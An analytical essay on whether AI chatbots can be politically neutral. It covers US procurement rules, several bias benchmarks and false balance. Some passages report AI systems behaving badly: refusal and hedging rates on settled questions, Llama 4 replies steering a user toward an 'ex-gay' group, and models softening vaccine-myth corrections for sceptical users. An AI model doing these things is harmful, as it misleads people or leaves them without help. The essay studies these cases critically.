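# The argument that political neutrality in AI is impossible or misleading

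## What political neutrality in AI means, and the case for it

Political neutrality in AI means that a system does not favour some political viewpoints over others. The systems discussed here are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The US government wants the models it buys to be neutral, and several of the companies that build them say they want the same. Anthropic trains Claude to be "even-handed", Elon Musk has vowed to make Grok politically neutral, and Meta has a policy of having its models present both sides of contested issues. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AI ethics and machine-learning scholars, argues that complete neutrality is neither attainable nor always desirable, and that developers should try to approximate it.

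Their definition above leaves open where to look for favouring. It could lie in a developer's intentions, the content of a single answer, the difference between two answers, or a reader's impression. US policy and the main tests differ in which of these they cover, which is why the same model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Where a model's politics come from

Political bias can enter a language model at several stages of its development. Developers first choose the training text, from which the model learns facts, phrasings and attitudes. Human raters then compare or score the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind of answer the raters liked. Fisher and colleagues point out that both the text and the raters can introduce political bias, usually by accident but sometimes deliberately.

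Written rules also shape a model's answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards Claude for showing during training. One of them is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic uses its own to ask for neutral terminology and no unsolicited political opinions, and found that the system prompt can substantially change the answers. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to keep those standards and can configure it to reflect their own views. So a claim that "Claude is neutral" or "Grok is biased" is a claim about a particular version with particular instructions.

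### The case for neutrality

The moral argument for neutrality is that people are entitled to make up their own minds about politics, and a tool that nudges them towards one side without being asked interferes with their autonomy. Although Fisher and colleagues reject full neutrality, they set out this case fairly, saying that neutrality leaves decisions to individuals, admits that values conflict, and pays equal respect to people who hold different ones. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own product, saying that a model fails to respect users' independence, and fails to help them reach a judgment, if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments at all.

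A second argument for neutrality is that evidence can settle questions of fact but not questions of value, which are about what people should do or prize. The death penalty is largely a question of value. Two people can agree on what it costs and whom it has wrongly killed, and still disagree about it because one gives more weight to retribution and the other to mercy. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that such questions have no objectively correct answer that a developer could program in. A company that has its model answer them anyway passes on its own ranking of values to everyone who asks.

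Political bias in a model matters more than bias in one columnist among thousands, because a few companies supply most of the models in wide use. Hall and his co-authors estimate from a survey that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Fisher and colleagues cite several experiments in which a politically biased model shifted people's opinions and influenced their decisions. Hall adds that people treat a chatbot more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, and cannot easily see what assumptions went into its advice. He also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots move opinion more than older media do.

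The US Fairness Doctrine is a precedent for requiring neutrality in a powerful medium. From 1949 to 1987 it required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce and listeners could not count on the market to bring them every argument. Whether AI resembles that situation depends on how the AI market develops. The case for making each model neutral weakens if many models with openly different politics compete, because a user who dislikes one can switch, but switching does little good if most models lean the same way.

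### How the demand became US policy

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the time (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order cites examples such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. It applies only to what the government buys, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

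Federal agencies may buy only language models that developers have built in line with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

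The second principle bans only the judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it seems not to cover a slant that a model picks up from its training text without anyone intending it. The order also directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt or the results of evaluations. On this reading, a model with an openly declared viewpoint could qualify, which makes the principle closer to a labelling rule than to a demand for neutrality in Fisher and colleagues' sense. The only dogma the order names comes from one side of American politics.

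The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word but drops the order's phrase "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

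As evidence, agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document on the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for more: what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, what the system prompt tells the model to do when information is contradictory or open to interpretation, which outputs the filters block, and how the model performed on bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The memorandum sets no pass mark and requires no particular method, and vendors can run the tests themselves. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the memorandum as in force until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

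### How researchers test for neutrality

Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025, as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Even-handedness here means answering opposing sides with equal depth, engagement and quality. The test uses prompt pairs, which are two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, and compares the model's responses. In Anthropic's example, both prompts concern healthcare policy, one from the Democratic side and the other from the Republican side. A model scores badly if it answers the first with three detailed paragraphs and the second with a few bullet points.

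Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The grading also covered how often a model refused a request, which was rare (9% at most, for Llama 4), and how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view, for which the best score was only 46%. A model that writes two equally one-sided essays, one for each party, still counts as perfectly even-handed, because the test compares the answers with each other and doesn't measure the balance within each.

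Anthropic used its own model to grade its models, which raises a concern about bias. To check the results, the company had GPT-5 grade a subsample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Hall is unconvinced because models that share a bias may agree with one another and still miss it, and in his research models' ratings of slant often diverged from those of ordinary Americans. He also thinks the public won't trust companies that grade their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly US politics and allows only one reply per prompt, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

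Scores have since risen. Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in a 2026 update on election safeguards. By October 2026 it was claiming 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. It ran its own test of 36 pairs, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That sample is too small to confirm a 99% rate, but the results give no reason to suspect a large imbalance. When scores are this close to 100%, the test is of little use for distinguishing between good models.

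The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers judge whether an answer is neutral. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to a sample of Americans, who compared them in pairs and said which way they leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. By this measure, an answer is neutral if readers, on average, do not see it as leaning either way.

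Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw it in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, with four times the perceived slant of Google's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, Musk's company, ranked second for left-leaning slant. In a later run in late summer 2025, Hall found xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of all.

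Most of the study's questions were about values, which partly answers the objection that people call an answer biased whenever it contains a fact they dislike. When asked about the death penalty, for instance, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers saw that answer as left-leaning, a reaction that is hard to explain as a dislike of facts. Still, perception is an unreliable guide when facts are in dispute, and Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh it.

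The study also offers a practical argument for neutrality. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, and readers found them less slanted and better. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people prefer models that reinforce their own views. The findings may be compatible, since rating anonymous answers in a survey differs from choosing a chatbot to talk to every day.

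In June 2026 the *Washington Post* ran a test along similar lines on six newer models, but it judged the answers by their content. An answer counted as balanced if it gave both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results, and four of the developers also appear in Anthropic's test:

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the *Post*'s test, June 2026 |
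|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the models are different versions, but version changes are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them. Google, xAI and Anthropic are practically tied on the first measure, but on the second Google's model leans far less often than the other two. A model that helps both parties equally well may still lean when someone asks whether the country should keep the death penalty. A developer's declared politics doesn't predict the result either. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

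Gemini did best on all three tests, and 93% of its answers to the *Post* represented both sides. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. Under the *Post*'s measure, this made its answer more balanced than the others. The Decoder objected to the measure, arguing that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a model that included it for the sake of balance would be treating facts and basic rights as matters of opinion.

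## Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible both in theory, because of what neutrality is, and in practice, because of how developers build language models. Whether they are right depends on what a model has to be neutral about. A football referee isn't neutral between fair play and cheating but can be neutral between the two teams. Similarly, a model might treat supporters and opponents of the death penalty alike without being neutral on every political question. Several of the arguments rule out only neutrality on everything at once.

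### Tolerance and the political centre

Neutrality itself rests on values. Anyone who presents both sides of a dispute assumes that people should hear their opponents out, and Fisher and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, conclude that the idea of neutrality already favours tolerance and civility. A model can still be neutral between two sides that both accept those values, as most supporters and opponents of higher taxes do. But an answer that presents both sides can't be neutral between someone who wants a debate and someone who thinks the other side doesn't deserve a hearing. In an experiment described below, one participant disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

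The political centre isn't neutral either, since moderate views have their own supporters and opponents. If one party wants to ban abortion and another wants no limits, a model that recommends a limit at fifteen weeks favours the moderate position. This objection is stronger against a model that offers a compromise as its own view than against one that lays out all the positions, including the moderate one, and recommends none. The latter still has to choose which arguments to include and how to word them, and those choices can favour a side, though they don't have to.

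A middling score is also hard to interpret. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They gave each model 77 kinds of writing task on each of 107 policy proposals, with every task framed neutrally, in favour and against, for 148,302 prompts in all. Another model graded each text from wholly in favour of the proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2). The researchers had not finished checking those grades against human judgment. On the 97 proposals where they knew the views of all eight parties in parliament, every model was closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), names Grok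 as the exception.

That result comes partly from how the scores were calculated. The researchers coded each party's view as ±1 or ±2, never zero, so a model that scored zero on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party stood for. A score near zero can come from either balanced texts or one-sided texts that cancel out. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok did so on nine.

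The wording of a request also mattered. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals pull in opposite directions. They seem to have followed the request more than any view about gender. Grok took the conservative side both times, opposing the new category (−0.46) and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92). It also leaned further than the others towards tougher policies on migration and crime. The models differ so much on the same proposals that a lean on a particular issue looks more like a result of developers' choices than something inevitable.

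### Inaction and unequal effects

Staying silent doesn't guarantee neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side, as when a country stays out of a war between a strong state and a weak one. A chatbot that refuses to discuss tenancy law, for example, does more harm to a tenant than to a landlord who has a lawyer.

There is evidence that chatbots favour existing arrangements. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how they gave six chatbots 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each plan once as new and once as already in place. The chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones, according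 to University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). In one case, a chatbot advised against making wind turbines pause for migrating birds, which would have reduced their emissions savings by 1%, but advised keeping the pause when it was already policy.

Because only the starting point changed, this is good evidence of a lean towards existing policy. It is weaker evidence for the argument about inaction, since the chatbots were giving advice, not staying silent, and a developer could train them to weigh both versions alike. Existing policy also doesn't always serve the stronger side. In the wind turbine case, it protects birds. The lean varies with the task, too. The chatbots showed no strong status quo bias about recipes or home heating, and in the Swedish study no model wrote mostly against any neutrally framed proposal, even though many would have changed the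 law. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a similar pattern outside climate policy, with models endorsing inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did.

Political philosophers have replied that a policy can be neutral even if its effects are unequal. Will Kymlicka, in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), distinguished neutrality of consequences, where a policy helps every way of life equally, from neutrality of justification, where nobody defends the policy by ranking one way of life above another. Religious freedom can be neutral in its justification even if some churches lose members because of it. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable and didn't ask for it. An AI developer meets the standard of neutral justification if its reasons for a design choice never include the belief that one side is right about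 abortion or taxes.

So neutrality of justification is possible, even between many sides at once, but it gives users little assurance. A developer with impartial reasons can still release a slanted model if the training text leans one way. The US executive order covers only deliberate slant, so it doesn't address this case either.

Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully check for neutrality, because the effects of an action are uncertain and nobody can be sure of a decision-maker's intent. But an AI could be neutral even if nobody could prove it, just as a coin can be fair even though no number of tosses would prove it. Tests can also reveal a strong bias, as enough tosses will reveal a badly loaded coin. Researchers can examine an AI's answers without knowing what the developer intended or how readers later voted.

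### Values in the design

Fisher and colleagues argue that, in practice, random sampling adds to the bias from training text and raters. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it could be neutral on average and still give one user a slanted answer. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites an audit of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine, in which repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of the prompts.

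These are problems with current engineering, and Fisher and colleagues describe them as an unsolved research challenge. The same paper on robustness cites 36 weeks of tests in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and hedged more. A political lean in one version may shrink or change direction in the next.

An older argument holds that better engineering can't solve the problem, because every design carries values. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms. After its introduction, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to 600 in roughly a decade, although nobody had plotted against small growers. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They defined bias as systematic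 and unfair discrimination, and traced it to existing social attitudes, technical decisions and how people come to use a system.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences line by line and identified 59 values. Performance, generalisation and efficiency were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

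But a system can carry values without taking sides in a particular dispute. A preference for efficient algorithms doesn't commit a model to a view on abortion. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field's main values tend to centralise power, which is a political effect, but one that doesn't correspond neatly to the division between two parties. Friedman and Nissenbaum also assume in their definition that a system could be fair.

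Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, drop that assumption. They argue that bias is always relative to some standard. The law can supply a standard for a decision such as a loan, but an open-ended conversation has none. They prefer the term positionality, which comes from feminist theory and refers to the social and political standpoint from which someone speaks. In their account, a model acquires its position in layers: its training text, fine-tuning, system prompt, application and conversation. At each layer, they distinguish the makers' own position, the behaviour the makers intend and the behaviour that results. For example, the developers of the C4 training corpus meant to filter out harmful content but also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

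Murray-Rust and colleagues are concerned that people treat a model as a speaker and find it more credible than they should, and a claim to neutrality adds to that credibility. They don't claim that a model has lived experience or can answer for what it writes. Their concern is a good reason for developers to be open about where a model's answers come from. It doesn't rule out neutrality between two named sides, because a referee can be neutral while having a background and a point of view.

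The choice of raters shows how one design decision can reach an answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked Americans on opposite sides of 20 issues to rate AI answers, where 0 is strong disapproval, 0.5 is the midpoint and 1 is strong approval. Their averages for four kinds of answer from GPT 5.4 were:

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
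|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced, with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default, with no instruction about sides | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Suppose a company trains its model to give the answer its raters like best on average. If the raters are all conservative or all liberal, the model will learn to give their side's answer. On these figures, the balanced answer has the highest average rating whenever conservatives make up between about 27% and 78% of the raters. A lopsided panel can therefore produce a partisan model even if nobody intends it, but the company doesn't need a perfectly neutral panel to avoid that. The range would differ from issue to issue, and real training involves more than average approval.

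### Whether "closer to neutral" makes sense

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues rely on this when they say that developers should approximate it. But if there is no neutral point, it isn't obvious what a model would be getting closer to.

Researchers can compare how neutral two answers are if they name two sides and use one measure. If the measure is approval, the neutral point is equal approval from both sides. In the table, GPT's balanced answer, with a gap of 0.01 between the sides, is closer to that point than the default answer, with a gap of 0.12. This comparison doesn't require a definition of neutrality for the rest of politics. It no longer gives a clear result when measures disagree, as Anthropic's and the *Washington Post*'s tests seem to do about Grok. To call one model more neutral than another, a researcher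 has to specify the sides and the measure, and that choice involves values.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues accept that any answer to a controversial question, short of a refusal, must take some view. They reject the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. Drawing on conflict mediation, they say the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides.

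They turn this into a measure called maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. An answer that both sides dislike equally doesn't qualify if another would please both more. If the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, exactly one point on it has equal approval.

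To test the idea, Stray and colleagues chose 20 US policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts that ranged from strongly for to strongly against. Five models gave their default answers to each prompt, and GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one. The 7,434 participants each stated their own positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements about approval, fairness, trust and similar qualities. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

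On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, but 0.60 is only a little above the midpoint, and averages rarely passed 0.70. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the runners-up. Participants approved more of answers that took their own side, but on average their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower. The gap reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. Grok's default answers were almost equally popular with both sides (0.60 and 0.61) but reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues, because other answers usually pleased people more.

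These results show that one answer can win similar approval from people who disagree, which is enough to refute the claim that neutrality between two named sides is always impossible. They don't show that the measure is free of values. Someone has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, so the list of sides would change with the population. Someone also has to decide that equal approval matters more than total approval. Under this measure, an answer that scores 0.60 with both sides ranks above one that scores 0.90 with one side and 0.59 with the other.

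Giving each side equal weight is also a choice, since a side with a tenth of the population then counts as much as a side with the rest. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal weight helps minorities. They add that people often dispute which side has more power, and that favouring either side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

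People can also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues left out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing, and asked questions such as whether people favour a carbon tax. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

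## When equal treatment becomes false balance

Equal treatment becomes false balance when it presents two claims as comparably credible even though the evidence for them is very unequal. Guidance from PBS, the US public broadcaster, gives the example of a local station covering volunteers who clean up a coastline after a severe storm. If the story mentions climate change, fairness does not require equal coverage for people who deny it, because that would make the two positions seem to have equal merit. Fisher and colleagues call false balance "both-sidesism" and list it among the drawbacks of presenting opposing views equally.

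The argument is that when a source gives two positions equal space, readers infer that they are about equally credible. But some claims that divide the parties have far more evidence against them than for them. A symmetric answer about such a claim misleads readers about the evidence, even if every sentence in it is true. This argument applies even if neutrality is possible, because a model could mislead people by treating the two sides identically.

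If someone asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, a symmetric answer might give one paragraph to parents who noticed symptoms soon after a vaccination and another of equal length to the medical bodies that deny a link. This would hide the difference in evidence between the two views. The suspicion of a link comes largely from a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Anders Hviid and colleagues found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had no higher rate of autism than those who had not.

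The claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election is similar. Trump and his allies brought more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Trump's own attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. The Associated Press found fewer than 475 potential cases of voter fraud in six contested states, which Biden had won by a combined 311,257 votes.

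Both topics also raise questions of value. Whether schools should require vaccination depends partly on how much weight parental choice deserves, and whether voters should have to show identification depends partly on how people weigh security against access. A model can set out both sides of those disputes and still answer the factual questions plainly, though the factual answers will probably lose it some approval. In polls after the election, most Republicans said that Biden had not won legitimately, so an answer that pleased both parties equally might have to be vague about who won.

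### The same standard or the same verdict

A supporter of neutrality can accept all this by defining neutrality as applying the same standard to each side, even if one side fails to meet it. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2018) published a proposal for doing this in news coverage. A story would open with a neutral headline and the undisputed facts, and the journalist would then test each party's statements against the evidence.

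OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has an example from outside politics. A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. Because the proofs are identical, they must get the same score. If Maria's proof had contained a mistake, she would have scored lower under the same standard.

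Fisher and colleagues' political example is harder to interpret. Under what they call uniform neutrality, a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump and Barack Obama should express similar sentiments about both. They accept that each answer could still be biased. The rule is reasonable for questions about the model's feelings, because a chatbot should not tell millions of people which president to like. It could decline both questions or describe what supporters and critics say about each man.

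The rule works badly if it is extended from sentiment to assessments of what the two men did. Trump said he had won the 2020 election. Obama promised people who liked their health insurance plans that they could keep them, and in 2013 insurers cancelled the plans of several million people. By the same standard of accuracy, both statements were false, and a model should say so. But it need not find the same number of falsehoods in each man's record. If one president made more false statements, a model could reach equal totals only by applying a stricter standard to the other.

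But a biased model can also produce unequal verdicts, and its developer can defend them by saying that the facts were unequal. One way to check is to keep the evidence fixed and change only the party, as with Mike and Maria. A researcher could describe an invented senator's conduct, label the senator a Republican in one prompt and a Democrat in the other, and compare the judgments. Anthropic's paired-prompt test differs because each pair requests arguments for different positions, and the evidence for those positions may differ.

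### How false balance affects readers

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff gave the best-known account of false balance in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it, although the scientific bodies that had assessed the question had concluded that humans were contributing. The study doesn't show how readers interpreted this coverage.

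Derek Koehler tested the effects of false balance in experiments published in 2016. He told participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and showed some of them comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and were worse at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from issues that divided them. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues with a strong consensus.

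Koehler's participants already had the full count and could have used it to discount the comments, but the comments still influenced them. An obvious way for a chatbot to avoid false balance is to present both sides and add that most experts reject one of them. Koehler's evidence suggests this would help less than one might expect. However, his participants read short comments from experts and did not talk to a chatbot that could explain why one side's evidence was weak.

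### Llama 4 and "both sides"

Meta took the both-sides approach with its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025. The company wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", according to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. It wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

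In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the move "a pretty blatant ideological play" to win over the Trump administration. The same article cites 2023 research in which an earlier Llama model gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested, which casts doubt on Meta's account of its starting point. But Hanna's criticism concerns Meta's motive, and a company can adopt a sensible policy for a cynical reason, so the models' answers are better evidence of whether the policy is sensible.

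GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, tested Llama 4 on conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. The major medical and psychiatric associations have condemned the practice. Jenni Olson of GLAAD described the test in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It* (Hendrix, 2026). The prompt asked for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase that promoters of the practice use, but that a person struggling with their sexuality might also use. Llama's first reply warned that conversion therapy was harmful and suggested support services. The second and third replies added, in substance, that some people had found other options helpful, and pointed to an "ex-gay" organisation.

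Those later replies are a good example of false balance, because they offered a discredited treatment as one more option to someone who might act on it. They are weak evidence about Meta's policy, however. GLAAD described only a few replies and did not compare them with those of an older Llama model, so Llama may have given similar replies before Meta set out to present both sides. Meta's rules prohibit promoting conversion therapy, which suggests that the company did not intend these replies. Olson said in July 2026 that GLAAD did not know whether the model still gave such answers.

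GLAAD repeated the finding in a June 2026 report, in which its chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, wrote that "neutrality is no longer an option" (Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* previewed the report). The Llama replies support a narrower conclusion, that a model shouldn't be neutral about whether conversion therapy works and whether it does harm, because those are questions of fact. The replies give little guidance on how a model should handle a dispute over, for instance, how far the law should restrict religious counselling.

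### Whether models fall into false balance

A larger experiment found less false balance than critics might expect. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The experiment kept the question the same but varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some prompts asked about established facts, and others put forward a myth that the model should have corrected.

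None of the models shifted to false balance when the user was sceptical. On climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the scientific consensus about three times as often with a strong sceptic as with a neutral user. Qwen also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so Cheon had a separate judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

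Vaccines were the exception, as Llama's corrections of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was strongly sceptical, whereas its corrections of climate myths had become stronger. The drop was small, but it affected the people most likely to act on the myth. Qwen didn't show this reversal, so not all models have the problem. In longer conversations, with five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama stated established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, although Cheon tested only a modest number of questions this way.

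Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial models behave similarly. Fisher and colleagues tested some larger models, now out of date, and found a different kind of hesitation. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time. If those rights are as settled as Fisher and colleagues assume, Claude was treating agreed principles as open to debate.

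Their test also shows how easily a measure of neutrality can fail to detect false balance. When a user asked about a conspiracy theory in good faith, for example by asking for the arguments for and against it, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 82% of the time. Fisher and colleagues counted this as the desired behaviour, which is defensible because the user had asked for both sides. But an answer that set out both sides and then explained that the theory was false would fall into the same category as one that left the question open, even though only the latter is false balance.

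### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to avoid false balance. OpenAI says a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context and different perspectives without taking a side. If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly rather than resort to "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but shouldn't try to persuade the user.

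The *Model Spec* also treats some moral questions as settled. It tells models to say that genocide and slavery are wrong, so OpenAI does not claim to be neutral about everything.

For topics with several perspectives, the *Model Spec* calls for attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. The claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is widely accepted but has very little evidential support, and the rule doesn't specify which should count for more. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user asks why vaccines cause autism, because an answer that never questions the premise would mislead even if it didn't present multiple sides.

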